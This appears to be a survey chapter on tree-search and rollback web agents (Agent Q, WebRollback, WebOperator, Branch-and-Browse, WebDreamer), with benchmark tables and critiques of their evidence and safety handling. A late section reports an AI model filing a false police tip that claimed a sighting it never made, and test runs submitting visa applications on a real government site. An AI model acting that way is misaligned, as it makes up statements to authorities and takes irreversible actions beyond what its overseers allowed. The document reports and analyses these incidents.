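The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one. For a preferred action a⁺ and a rejected action a⁻, the method minimises:

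−log σ( β log [π(a⁺|h) / π₀(a⁺|h)] − β log [π(a⁻|h) / π₀(a⁻|h)] )

π is the model in training, π₀ is the model that generated the data, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from π₀. If the pairs reflect the true values, the ideal result is a model that chooses each action with probability proportional to π₀(a|h) × exp(Q(h, a)/β). For example, if two actions start out equally likely, have values of 0.8 and 0.3, and β is 0.5, their probabilities become 73% and 27%.

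Comparing two actions from the same page is more precise than comparing whole attempts, because the resulting branches differ at a known step. A failed booking may contain twelve sensible steps and one bad one, and training that rejects the whole attempt discourages all thirteen.

Putta and colleagues tested the method on WebShop with a model fine-tuned from Mixtral, using 11,000 tasks for training and 1,087 for testing. They also tested it on the live restaurant-booking site OpenTable with Llama-3-70B. Bookings took an average of 13.9 steps, compared with 6.8 for WebShop purchases. On OpenTable, they used GPT-4V to check whether the agent had set the date, time and party size correctly, entered the user's details and clicked to complete the reservation.

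| Agent | WebShop | OpenTable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| Trained on successful attempts only | 31.3% | 67.2% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 40.6% | 71.8% |
| Agent Q, no search at run time | about 41.5% | 81.7% |
| Untrained base model with search | 48.4% | not reported |
| Trained on successful attempts, with search | not reported | 84.3% |
| Agent Q with search | 50.5% | 95.4% |

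The WebShop figure for DPO comes from the paper's text; a figure caption gives 37.5%. People averaged 50.0% on WebShop.

Agent Q's headline result is a 340% relative gain in success rate on OpenTable, from 18.6% to 81.7%. One round of ordinary training on 600 successful attempts produced 48.6 of those 63.1 percentage points. Preference pairs from the search tree account for a smaller part. Agent Q scored 9.9 points higher than DPO trained on whole attempts, and 6.5 points higher than a version that used the tree without the critic's scores.

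On WebShop, training with the search data scored about 0.9 points higher than DPO on whole attempts, a small gain that Putta and colleagues attribute to the tasks being short. Run-time search helped much more, raising the untrained model's score by 19.8 points. The DPO-trained agent nearly always picked an item from the first page of results and rarely looked at the next page, a habit that search can correct.

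On OpenTable, run-time search added 17.1 points to the model trained on successful attempts. Agent Q's training added 14.5 points to the same model without run-time search. Search still helped after that training, adding another 13.7 points.

The GPT-4V judge that produced these scores also supplied the training rewards, so the model may have learned some behaviors that the judge wrongly counts as successes. The search algorithm also receives a success or failure signal at the end of every attempt. If the run-time version had this signal too, part of its gain comes from retrying after a known failure.

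### Agent Alpha: tree search with newer models

Most of these results come from models of 2023 and 2024. Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, ran MCTS with GPT-5.2 on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, some of them in the Chrome browser. Agent Alpha completed 77.29% of the tasks, compared with 72.58% for the best earlier system, Agent S3, which makes ten complete attempts and picks one. People complete about 72%. However, Agent S3 used different base models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

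In a second test, both systems used the smaller GPT-5-mini. Agent Alpha completed 64.27% of the tasks, and Agent S3, with three attempts, completed 54.29%. Agent Alpha solved 56 of the 165 tasks that Agent S3 had failed, but its net gain was about 36 tasks, which implies that it failed about 20 that Agent S3 had solved. On tasks they completed, Agent Alpha averaged 1,116.5 seconds and Agent S3 averaged 313.37, so the paper's claim of better results "under equivalent compute" doesn't hold for time.

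Agent Alpha's judge scores all the actions from one state together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Scoring them separately lowered the success rate from 64.27% to 57.96%. Agent Alpha also removes near-duplicate actions, such as two clicks a couple of pixels apart on the same button, so that the search doesn't try the same action twice.

Like WebPilot, Agent Alpha passes the highest value up the search tree instead of the average. Switching to the average cut the success rate to 45.42%, below the rate for Agent S3's three independent attempts, so a tree search with an unsuitable update rule can do worse than no tree. Tang and colleagues argue that a small difference in one action on a computer can decide the outcome, and that averaging hides this difference.

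The gains levelled off at about 20 rounds and five actions per state, and they were smaller in the browser. In the main test, Agent Alpha completed 67.39% of the Chrome tasks, while another system completed 69.48%.

### Too many visits for a live site

MCTS has to return to earlier states repeatedly. To try five actions from one page, the program must restore that page four times, and every new round starts again from the root. At Agent Alpha's settings, 20 rounds with five actions each can mean 100 branches. Zhou, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that LATS needs an environment that can return to earlier states, and argue that many environments can. In a text-only task, the program can do this by putting the earlier text back in the prompt, but on a shopping site that would not undo changes to the cart. Restoring states is unreliable even in a controlled environment, and Tang and colleagues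 list restoration errors among the three main causes of their agent's remaining failures.

On real sites, extra attempts can also do harm. To succeed on OpenTable, an agent has to click the button that completes the reservation, so a search that runs several attempts could book several tables. Putta and colleagues warn that mistakes with emails, payments and official filings may be hard to reverse. They suggest more safety checks and human involvement, and say a less risky search strategy might suit live sites better.

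*Mango* (2026) criticises tree-search agents for making some avoidable visits by discovering a site's structure link by link from the home page. Its agent uses the site's overall structure to pick promising addresses, then divides its budget among them according to how well each is doing. It beat a version that used MCTS by 5.2 to 17.1 percentage points.

Another option is to search only during training and run the trained model without search. The main evidence is Agent Q's 81.7% success rate on OpenTable. The search data can also train a separate model to judge actions. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024), MCTS on WebShop produces pairs of better and worse actions, which are used to train a model that guides a GPT-4o-mini agent's choices. *WebSynthesis* (2025) runs the search with a world model to generate attempts for training.

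Training still requires an environment the agent can search, though. *CoMAP* (2026), a method for training an agent together with a world model, restores earlier states only in an initial offline phase, not while the finished agent is working. That phase suits sandboxes, and extending it to live sites with irreversible actions remains future work. Agent Q was trained on a live site but tested on the same one, so its results don't show whether the model would also be better at booking on a site it had never searched.

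A developer can also train an agent on ordinary attempts, without tree search. *OpenWebRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning on live websites, where the system must handle pop-ups, layout changes, network errors and defences against automated visitors. Each attempt runs in its own isolated browser, so a crash or an old cookie in one doesn't affect the others, but any order the agent places during training is still real.

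## WebRollback: letting the model decide when to go back

*WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a lighter method than Monte Carlo tree search. Its agent follows one path in one browser and goes back only when the base model decides that the path has gone wrong. The model also chooses which earlier step to return to.

### Why the highest-scored page can mislead

Zhang and colleagues start from a weakness of best-first search. A page on the correct route often contains no sign that it leads to the goal. In an online shop, the way to the cheapest red blanket may run through a department page that lists only "Bedding", "Throws" and "Curtains", which a value function is unlikely to score highly. If a promotion for red cushions scores slightly higher, the search moves there and leaves the correct route unfinished.

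WebRollback also argues against exploring several paths in parallel, as some methods for text reasoning do, because each path would need its own browser. In its preliminary experiments, beam search, which keeps a few of the best paths at once, was much less effective and efficient than the methods it went on to compare.

### Act, judge, then continue or return

The agent starts on the site's home page. Until the model stops or the step limit runs out, the program repeats this loop:

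1. The base model reads the current page and proposes an action, which the program executes.
2. A critique module compares the pages before and after the action and outputs "continue" or "back".
3. After "continue", the program adds the new page to the history.
4. After "back", a rollback module receives the numbered list of earlier steps and outputs the number of the step to return to.
5. The program loads the address it saved for that step and deletes all later steps from the history.

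All three modules are the same base model with different prompts. The critique prompt tells the model to go back only when it is sure that the current state offers no meaningful progress. If a page merely shows no immediate result, the prompt tells the model to try a few more steps, such as scrolling further. This makes the agent less likely to leave a correct page because it looks unremarkable.

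The rollback module also writes a short lesson from the abandoned steps. The program adds this lesson to later action prompts, along with a list of actions the agent has already tried from the restored page. These notes help keep the model from repeating the same choice.

### A rollback of two steps

Suppose the agent has to report the price of the cheapest red blanket in an online shop. The pages in this example are invented, but the sequence follows a diagram in the WebRollback paper.

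| Step | Action | Resulting page | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the "Home" department | A list of sections: Bedding, Throws, Curtains | Continue |
| 2 | Open "Bedding" | Sheets and duvet covers | Continue |
| 3 | Filter by red | Red sheets, no blankets | Back |

The agent makes the mistake at step 2 but notices it only at step 3, so the rollback module chooses page 1 and writes the lesson that the bedding section has no blankets. The program loads page 1's address and deletes step 2 from the history (it never added step 3). The next prompt contains the lesson and a note that the agent has already tried "Bedding" from this page, so the model opens "Throws".

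In the same diagram, a best-first search scores the three pages 0.45, 0.5 and 0.3. It would return to page 2, the bedding section, which has the highest score, and try another action there. It would go back to page 1 only after everything left to try from the bedding section scored below 0.45. A step-by-step agent could press the browser's back button twice, but it would have to choose to each time.

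### Three strategies on live sites

Zhang and colleagues compared a step-by-step agent, a best-first agent and the rollback agent on Mind2Web-Live and WebVoyager. The agents read accessibility trees and could take at most 16 steps per task. GPT-4o judged each attempt from a text record of its pages and actions and gave a score from 0 to 1 for partial success. The results are averages over three runs.

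The WebRollback evaluation excluded more than 50 sites that couldn't be reached reliably, including Amazon, Booking and GitHub. This left 342 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks and 42 from Mind2Web-Live, so the scores aren't comparable with scores on the full test sets. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ran on a random sample of 100 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks fully completed, with the spread across runs.

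| Base model | Tasks | Step-by-step | Best-first | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% ± 3.6 | 21.2% ± 0.4 | 24.1% ± 1.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | WebVoyager | 38.1% ± 1.7 | 39.8% ± 3.2 | 44.3% ± 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% ± 0.7 | 23.8% ± 1.2 | 27.4% ± 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WebVoyager | 49.6% ± 1.6 | 48.0% ± 2.3 | 51.9% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100-task sample | 29.5% ± 0.5 | 28.2% ± 1.2 | 34.9% ± 3.5 |
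| GPT-4o | 100-task sample | 38.5% ± 0.5 | 32.8% ± 1.5 | 43.5% ± 1.5 |

The rollback agent came first in every row, but some of its leads are too small to distinguish from noise. Its range overlaps with the step-by-step agent's for Llama on Mind2Web-Live and for Qwen on WebVoyager. The clearest result on a large set of tasks is Llama's on WebVoyager, where rollback added 6.2 percentage points, or about 21 tasks. Even there, the ranges of the rollback and best-first agents meet at 43.0%.

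The Mind2Web-Live results are weak evidence by themselves, since one task out of 42 is worth 2.4 points. The size of that set is also in doubt, because three runs on 42 tasks could average 26.98% or 27.78%, but not the 27.36% that Zhang and colleagues report for Qwen. On the 100-task sample, the spreads are small, and rollback's doesn't overlap with the other agents'. But the spreads measure only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, and a different sample of 100 could have changed the gaps between agents.

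Best-first search did no better than acting step by step. The spreads of these two agents overlap in five of the six rows, and with GPT-4o, best-first search scored 5.7 points lower. Koh and colleagues' best-first search did raise GPT-4o's scores in sandboxes, but it averaged 20 judgments per page and could explore without using up its action limit. Zhang and colleagues used the score from the critique, a number from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5, and mention no averaging. Every exploratory action also used up one of the 16 steps. Their results therefore count against best-first search on live sites with an apparently unaveraged score and a 16-step limit, and are weaker evidence about best-first search in general.

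On Mind2Web-Live with Qwen, best-first search had a higher average partial score than rollback (48.8% against 45.6%) but completed fewer tasks. This may be because it finds promising pages more often but leaves them too soon.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar pattern on other kinds of task, including household chores in a text game, simulated science experiments and general research questions. With each of three base models, the Monte Carlo search agent LATS had a lower average success rate than a plain ReAct agent. Yu and colleagues' agent, which goes back when a model reviewing the attempt advises it, beat ReAct with all three. An older rollback method, GA-Rollback, lost to ReAct with the two stronger models. On the science tasks, GA-Rollback went back about three times per task, while Yu and colleagues' agent went back about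 once. Frequent rollbacks seem to hurt performance even when a model chooses them.

### Steps, switches and getting stuck

The rollback agent changed state less often than best-first search. With GPT-4o, it averaged 3.5 switches per task, compared with 7.0 for best-first search, which switched more than once every two steps. With Llama on WebVoyager, the averages were 3.2 and 5.3. All three agents averaged about 12 steps per task in both tests.

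For the same number of steps, the rollback agent makes more model calls than a step-by-step agent without a critique, because it calls the model for an action and a critique at every step, and once more for each rollback. With GPT-4o, it makes about 26 calls per task, compared with about 12 for the step-by-step agent. This is still far fewer than the hundreds of outputs that a single full search can take in Koh and colleagues' method.

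The step limit also slightly favours rollback. In the published algorithm, returning to an earlier page happens inside a step and doesn't count towards the limit, while a step-by-step agent that presses "back" three times uses three of its 16 steps.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the limit from 8 to 32 steps on 100 tasks drawn from both test sets. At eight steps, the three agents did about equally well. So few steps leave little room to make a mistake, notice it and try something else. With more steps, both agents that can switch states improved faster than the step-by-step agent, and the rollback agent did best overall.

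WebRollback attributes the difference to how often an agent gets stuck. In 19% of its runs, the step-by-step agent wasted several steps before it recovered with a "restart" action or repeated "go back" actions. The same happened in 7% of the rollback agent's runs. That 7% can't include explicit rollbacks, because the agent averaged at least two of those per task in every test. The comparison therefore shows that explicit rollback replaced slower ways of recovering, not that the agent made fewer mistakes.

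Pressing "back" doesn't guarantee recovery either. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports that in 22 of 100 runs of a small web agent, the agent went back three or more times without settling on a new subgoal. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that desktop agents rarely restore an earlier state by themselves after an error, but that giving a model the explicit task of returning to a particular earlier state raised its success rate more than tenfold. This supports WebRollback's choice to ask about going back in a separate prompt.

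Bang and colleagues also tested where to resume, using desktop tasks that an agent had failed. With the same number of retries, resuming from an earlier step of the failed attempt worked better than starting over, even when they picked the step at random. The advantage was largest with few retries.

It is less clear which part of WebRollback produces the gain. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the agent without its lessons, or with rollbacks limited to one step, and they don't report how far back the agent usually went. Yu and colleagues did test rollback and written reflection separately on the simulated science tasks, with DeepSeek-V3 as the base model. ReAct completed 67.9% of the tasks, rollback alone 69.4%, written reflection alone 70.5%, and both together 76.8%. If the same holds on websites, the lessons matter about as much as the rollbacks.

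The method also needs a capable model. Without extra training, models of seven or eight billion parameters completed at most 13% of the WebVoyager tasks with any of the three strategies, and rollback barely helped them. After training on attempts by Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-8B reached 37.4% with rollback and 33.9% without it, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 33.8% with rollback and 28.8% without it. Hu, Fang and colleagues extended this approach in *WebCoT* by training models on written reasoning that includes reflection, branching and rollback.

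### What an address cannot restore

WebRollback returns to an earlier step by loading its address. This works well when the address determines the page, as it does for most articles and product pages. Like the back button, it can lose typed text and the scroll position, and it closes any open menu. It also loses a filter that the site applies without changing the address. If the blanket shop works that way, reloading the page would show blankets of every colour, but the agent's history would still include the red filter. The agent could then mistakenly report the price of the cheapest blue blanket.

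A blanket added to the cart also stays there after a rollback, but the history no longer includes the step that added it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a mismatch can hurt. Its agent chooses when and where to rewind, and the program restores both the agent's context and its files. Running GPT-5.4 on 82 software engineering tasks, the agent completed 87.8%, compared with 62.2% without rewinding. When the program restored the context but not the files, the rate fell to 43.9%, lower than without rewinding.

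The full gain probably wouldn't carry over to websites. After each failed submission, the benchmark showed the agent which requirement it had not yet met, and no shop does that. AgentRewind also can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, and almost everything an agent does on a website is a network request. Later web agents such as *WebOperator* check more than the address before they return to a page.

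Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that payments and sent emails need special handling. They suggest that future agents act more cautiously and record the state more fully before taking an action they can't reverse. The critique, like replanning after each action, comes too late to prevent a mistaken payment, and the action prompt has no rule about purchases or messages.

Rollback could make such a mistake worse. Suppose the agent pays for a blanket, the confirmation page shows the wrong size, and the critique outputs "back". The program reloads the cart page and removes the payment from the history, so the agent has a record of it only if the lesson or the list of tried actions mentions it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes the same danger for any agent restored to an earlier point. The agent may issue a slightly different request, which the outside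 service treats as new, and the customer pays twice.

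## WebOperator and Branch-and-Browse: going back when some actions cannot be undone

An agent that searches by trying different actions on a website has to return to earlier pages, and this can fail in two ways. The same clicks may lead to a different page the second time because the site has reordered a list or opened a pop-up. And once the agent has placed an order or deleted a file, the states the program saved earlier no longer exist, even if the pages look the same. Resetting a sandbox and replaying every click mostly avoids the first problem. WebRollback loads a saved address and checks for neither problem.

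*WebOperator*, a best-first search that Dihan, Hashem and colleagues published in December 2025, tries to handle both.

### Temporary and persistent state

Dihan and colleagues divide a site's state into temporary and persistent state. Temporary state includes the scroll position, half-filled forms, open menus and open tabs. Persistent state includes the data on the server, cookies and anything else the site stores in the browser. Loading a new address wipes most of the temporary state and leaves the persistent state unchanged.

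An action is safe if it changes only temporary state, as scrolling and opening a menu do. It counts as irreversible if it changes persistent state, which includes even adding a blanket to the cart or logging out.

### Three prompts, three candidate actions

Koh and colleagues sampled 20 replies from one prompt, and replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. WebOperator instead gives the model three prompts and takes one action from each reply. The prompts differ in how much of the agent's history they include, whether they contain examples of successful steps from past runs, and whether they use the user's instruction or a reworded version. For the instruction to set a GitLab status to "Resting due to leg injury", the reworded version lists subgoals and adds cautions, such as confirming that the new status appears after saving.

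The program then tries to catch bad actions before the browser executes them. It offers the model only the kinds of action the page allows, so "go back" isn't available on the first page. It rejects clicks on disabled or missing elements and tests a proposed address by loading it in a separate tab. After a rejection, the model receives an explanation and tries again, up to five times. Rejected attempts don't enter the agent's history.

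Next, GPT-4o scores each remaining action without executing it. At the start of the task it has written a checklist of milestones. For each item, it now judges whether the proposed action satisfies it, makes progress on it or does neither, and the score is the average over all items:

score = average of [P("yes") + 0.5 × P("in progress")]

The probabilities come from the model's output. If a checklist has three items, and the model assigns probability 1 to the first being done, the second being in progress and the third being untouched, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. In the GitLab example, the first of the three items is to log in, although the agent is already logged in and the prompt excludes such steps. An item like that adds about a third of a point to every candidate's score, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

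Scoring actions before executing them saves many page visits, but the model has to guess what lies behind a link. Koh and colleagues' value function instead scored a page that the browser had loaded.

Finally, the program merges equivalent actions and adds up their scores. If two prompts propose the same click and each proposal scores 0.4, the merged click scores 0.8 and ranks above a different action with 0.5.

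### Which action comes next

The frontier holds up to four untried actions, and the program recomputes their priorities before every choice. Safe actions normally go first. When the program trims the frontier, it keeps only the highest-scoring irreversible action, because executing one makes the others unreachable. The program doesn't execute an action that ends the attempt until the search has found a set number of such actions, which reduces the risk of answering too early.

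Each irreversible action lowers the frontier's limit by one, down to a minimum. If the frontier contains no safe action, the program executes the best irreversible one, but after a set number of these it prioritizes ending the attempt over executing another. These rules delay and limit irreversible actions but don't involve the user. Dihan and colleagues contrast the rules with separate safeguards such as WebGuard, a classifier that rates an action's risk and can block it, and InferAct, which warns the user before a risky command.

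### Two tests for irreversible actions

The program has to know which actions are irreversible, and it tests for this twice.

The first test runs before the action and uses only the page. It flags text entry that ends with the Enter key and clicks on buttons, except buttons that are disabled, open a pop-up, or have labels such as "back", "search", "refresh" or "export". It treats links as safe. If the user isn't logged in, it treats every action as safe.

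The second test runs after the action and checks the requests the browser sent to the server. A GET request normally only fetches data, but POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something, so they confirm that the action was irreversible.

Both tests can be wrong in either direction. The first test flags a "Show more reviews" button although it changes nothing, and it passes the "Place order" button in a shop that sells to guests because the customer hasn't logged in. In the WebArena runs, the second test confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first had flagged. That figure measures false alarms, which only postpone harmless clicks, but not how many irreversible actions the first test missed, which are the dangerous errors.

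The second test gives the wrong result when a site doesn't follow the usual conventions for requests. Some sites send ordinary searches as POST requests, and the program would then discard its whole search tree after a harmless search. An "Unsubscribe" link may take effect through a GET request, and then both tests miss it. Even when the second test is right, it detects the action only after it has happened.

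### Returning by checkpoint and trial replay

Suppose the agent opens the blanket category, ticks "Red" and opens the first blanket, which turns out to be expensive. The best remaining option in the frontier is to sort the filtered list by price, so the program must return to that list. In this shop, ticking "Red" doesn't change the page's address.

WebOperator first searches for the nearest checkpoint, a page that looks the same after a refresh and has a different address from the page before it. Here that is the category page, because the filtered list has the same address as the unfiltered one and so doesn't qualify. WebOperator loads the category page in a new tab and leaves the blanket's page open in the old one.

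Before it repeats the click on "Red", the program compares the new tab with the snapshot it saved on the first visit. It checks only that the "Red" checkbox still exists with the same label and state, and that the nearby elements in the accessibility tree haven't changed, because the whole page would rarely match on a real site. It then ticks the box and makes the same comparison for the sorting control. If everything matches, it closes the old tab and sorts the list.

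If the shop has sold its last red blanket and removed the checkbox, the comparison fails. The program closes the new tab, drops "sort by price" from the frontier and picks another action. The agent is still on the page it was on before. On a site that changes constantly, every replay may fail, and Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that the search then effectively becomes a step-by-step agent.

Once the second test confirms an irreversible action, the program makes the current page the new root of the tree and empties the frontier, so it can no longer return to earlier states. If the agent orders a blanket, the confirmation page becomes the new root, so no later replay can include the click on "Place order" and buy the blanket again. The agent can't undo the purchase, though, so if it ordered the wrong blanket, it has failed the task. It can also still navigate forward to the shop and place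 a second order.

Dihan and colleagues describe the trial replay as a reliable backup for cases where the tests miss an irreversible action, which seems too optimistic. The two tabs normally share the same login and server, so a trial in the new tab protects only the old tab's temporary state. If a link adds an item to the cart and both tests miss it, a replay that includes the link adds the item again. The comparison might detect the change if the cart's contents appear near the element in question, but only after the duplicate has been added.

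### How much of the gain comes from search

With GPT-4o and a budget of 20 steps per task, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 WebArena tasks, compared with 37.2% for WebPilot and 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' tree search. ScribeAgent, the best agent without search in the comparison, completed 53.0%. Dihan and colleagues copied the other agents' scores from the original papers, and the agents differ in much more than their search, although the paper describes the comparison with other search agents as "under identical conditions".

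WebOperator's prompts can include examples from a database of past successful runs on WebArena's own sites. The database comes from Go-Browse, a project that collected browsing data automatically. For the GitLab status task, the retrieved examples show the agent that "Edit profile" is in the user's avatar menu, which Koh and colleagues' agent had to find out for itself.

The score rose with the budget, from 24.4% at five steps to 42.7% at ten, 48.4% at 15 and 54.6% at 20. The increase is limited evidence about search, because the budget covers every step of the task, and many WebArena tasks need more than five actions even if the agent makes no mistakes.

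A better measure comes from an ablation on 155 tasks from WebArena-Lite, in which each version adds a feature to the one above it.

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed | Share | Actions generated per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step agent | 74 | 47.7% | 9.3 |
| Only possible kinds of action offered | 76 | 49.0% | 9.2 |
| Invalid actions rejected | 83 | 53.5% | 8.7 |
| Several candidate actions | 82 | 52.9% | 24.1 |
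| Equivalent actions merged | 84 | 54.2% | 25.4 |
| Varied prompts | 85 | 54.8% | 25.3 |
| Plain tree search | 80 | 51.6% | 24.8 |
| Irreversible actions handled, checkpoints | 80 | 51.6% | 27.1 |
| Priorities that depend on risk | 91 | 58.7% | 29.7 |
| Trial replay in a parallel tab | 93 | 60.0% | 31.3 |

The full system completed 19 more tasks than the step-by-step agent. Eleven of those came from better candidate actions, without any search, and nine of the eleven came from not offering or executing impossible actions. Search added the other eight, or 5.2 percentage points. With 155 tasks, each score has a standard error of about four points, so the contribution of search is uncertain.

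Adding a plain tree search to the best version without search lowered the score by five tasks. Four of the lost tasks were on the forum, where posts and votes change persistent state, and the agent recovered all four once it handled irreversible actions. This fits the idea that careless backtracking does damage. But with the same handling added, the agent lost four of the 26 map tasks, even though the map site is read-only. Swings of four tasks may therefore be mostly chance.

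Within the search, the changing priorities produced the largest gain, 11 tasks. Part of this gain may come from the rule that delays ending an attempt, since step-by-step agents often fail by answering too early. Dihan and colleagues didn't test that rule separately.

They also report that about 40% of successful WebArena runs returned to an earlier state at least once, and fewer than 3% did so five or more times. Some of these runs may not have needed backtracking, because a search can also leave a correct path and come back to it.

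The improved candidates are effective and take little computation. The step-by-step agent with validation generated 8.7 actions per task and completed 53.5% of tasks. The full system generated 31.3 actions per task and completed 60.0%, so it needed 3.6 times as many actions, each scored separately, to complete ten more tasks.

On live sites, WebOperator completed 82 of 129 WebVoyager tasks (63.6%), compared with 63 (48.8%) for AgentOccam. Eleven of the 19 additional successes came from the calculation site Wolfram Alpha and the paper archive arXiv, where an agent mostly searches and reads. The test includes only one task on Amazon and two on Booking, and both agents completed all three. The result therefore supports using WebOperator for finding information on live sites, but provides almost no evidence about how well it handles orders and payments.

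Some failures remain even when the agent can go back. On the forum, entering a web address in one field of the submission form causes a server error, but the error appears only after the agent has filled in the title and text and submitted the post. The agent can return to the form, but it cannot tell which field caused the error, so it keeps retrying and eventually fails.

### Branch-and-Browse: less time per search

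He, Cui and colleagues (2025) designed *Branch-and-Browse* mainly to make tree search faster. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. Like WebPilot, the agent divides a task into subtasks. For example, to find the best-selling brand of early 2022 on a shop's administration pages, it has to find the sales report, filter it by date, and then add up the sales for each brand. A model writes these subtasks before the agent has seen the site, so the model can revise the current subtask after every round of exploration, even if the agent made no progress.

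Within a subtask, the agent runs a best-first search with up to five actions per page. Three features save time:

- To return to an earlier state, the program loads the nearest saved address and repeats only the actions after it. This resembles WebOperator's checkpoints, but the program doesn't compare the result with a snapshot.
- While the agent works on one branch, a model examines pages that are waiting in the frontier. If the next action there is a click on a link with a known address, the program opens that address in advance. Typing and menu choices have to wait until the agent gets to the page.
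- The program keeps a record for each page address, with a summary of progress and a list of the actions the agent has tried there. If a click turned out to be useless in one branch, the record marks it as irrelevant, and the agent can avoid it when it reaches the same page from another branch.

The shared record is less reliable on sites where one address can show different states. If the filtered and unfiltered blanket lists have the same address, they share a record, and the agent may treat a click that failed on one list as useless on the other.

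Opening links in advance relies on the same assumption as WebOperator's first test, that following a link changes nothing. If a link logs the user out, opening it in advance could end the session even if the agent never visits that branch. He, Cui and colleagues don't treat irreversible actions separately. They tested the agent only in the sandbox, and for live sites they recommend controlling permissions, limiting the rate of requests and disclosing that an agent is at work.

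With GPT-4o, Branch-and-Browse completed 35.8% of WebArena tasks, 16.6 points (about 135 tasks) more than Koh and colleagues' tree search. As with WebPilot, the gap was widest on the forum (39.6 points) and GitLab (22.8 points). On tasks that span several sites, Branch-and-Browse completed only one more than tree search. Its overall score was still about ten points lower than that of AgentOccam with a judge.

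He, Cui and colleagues also varied the size of the search. A single-path version, which kept the shared record but did not branch, completed 23.9% of tasks. Looking one step ahead with five actions raised this to 31.5%, and looking five steps ahead added another 4.3 points. Koh and colleagues had also found that most of the benefit came from the first step. Search added 11.9 points in total, more than twice its contribution in WebOperator's ablation. The single-path agent was much weaker than WebOperator's, so it left more failures that search could fix, but the two tests also used different tasks.

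Branch-and-Browse averaged 12.4 minutes per task, 40.4% less than the 20.8 minutes of the older tree search. Opening pages in advance saved more time than shortening the replays did. However, each average includes only the tasks that agent completed, and Branch-and-Browse completed nearly twice as many, so the averages cover different sets of tasks. The single-path version took 8.2 minutes, so the full search still made the agent about 50% slower.

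### A false tip on a police website

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes incidents such as Anthropic's Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A tree search would have to recognise this kind of action, though the incidents did not come from tree-search experiments.

One test had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer. The site's records list the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to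 the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the model's instructions, which barred it from logging in or opening an account, buying anything, giving personal details and making destructive submissions. Anthropic acknowledged that the instructions left the model free to submit other forms. Sending a tip deletes nothing and costs nothing, so a model could easily conclude that the rule about destructive submissions didn't apply.

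EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, besides the tip, the company's tests filed 20 visa applications on a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The department hadn't processed any of them when they came to light. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

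A search makes this kind of mistake more likely, because it tries actions that a step-by-step agent would never get to. WebOperator's safeguards would probably not have stopped the tip either. The model had instructions not to log in, and WebOperator's first test treats every action as safe when the visitor isn't logged in, so the submit button would have counted as an ordinary click. The second test would probably have flagged the request, since forms of this kind normally use POST, but only after the tip had reached the site.

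## WebDreamer: predicting the next page instead of visiting it

An agent that clicks to find out what an action does can submit a form before the result has been evaluated. WebDreamer, introduced by Gu, Zhang and colleagues in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), predicts the result instead. A language model describes what each candidate action would do to the page, and the agent executes only the action whose predicted result looks best. The revised paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

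WebDreamer relies on what language models have learned about websites. Because their training data includes huge numbers of web pages, they can often predict that a click on "Electronics" will open a list of electronic goods, even on a shopping site that wasn't in that data.

### One step of the loop

At every page, the program goes through the same sequence:

1. GPT-4o proposes several actions, which the program samples in the same way as Koh and colleagues' tree search.
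2. GPT-4o receives the list again and drops the actions that are very unlikely to help. The prompt tells it to keep any action that might be useful later, and to keep at least one.
3. For each remaining action, the world model receives a screenshot of the current page and writes a short description of what would change.
4. GPT-4o scores each prediction as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages several predictions and several scores per action.
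5. The browser executes the action with the highest average, and the loop starts again from the real new page.

In symbols, aₜ = argmax score(sim(oₜ, a)), where a ranges over the actions left after step 2, sim is the world model and oₜ is the current observation. An attempt ends when the model issues the stop action, reaches the step limit or repeats an action more than three times.

Gu and colleagues took this loop from model predictive control, a technique in control engineering. A heating controller that uses it simulates the next few hours under several settings, applies the best one for a few minutes, then measures the real temperature and simulates again. The number of steps it simulates is the horizon, H. Because each new simulation starts from a real measurement, an error in one prediction doesn't carry over into the next. But on a website, a wrong prediction can still lead to a wrong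 click, and WebDreamer keeps no frontier of untried options to return to.

### Shopping for a disk

In the paper's example, a shopping agent has three candidate actions: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box. The world model simulates two steps for each. The "Electronics" branch gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks that link without trying the other two actions on the site.

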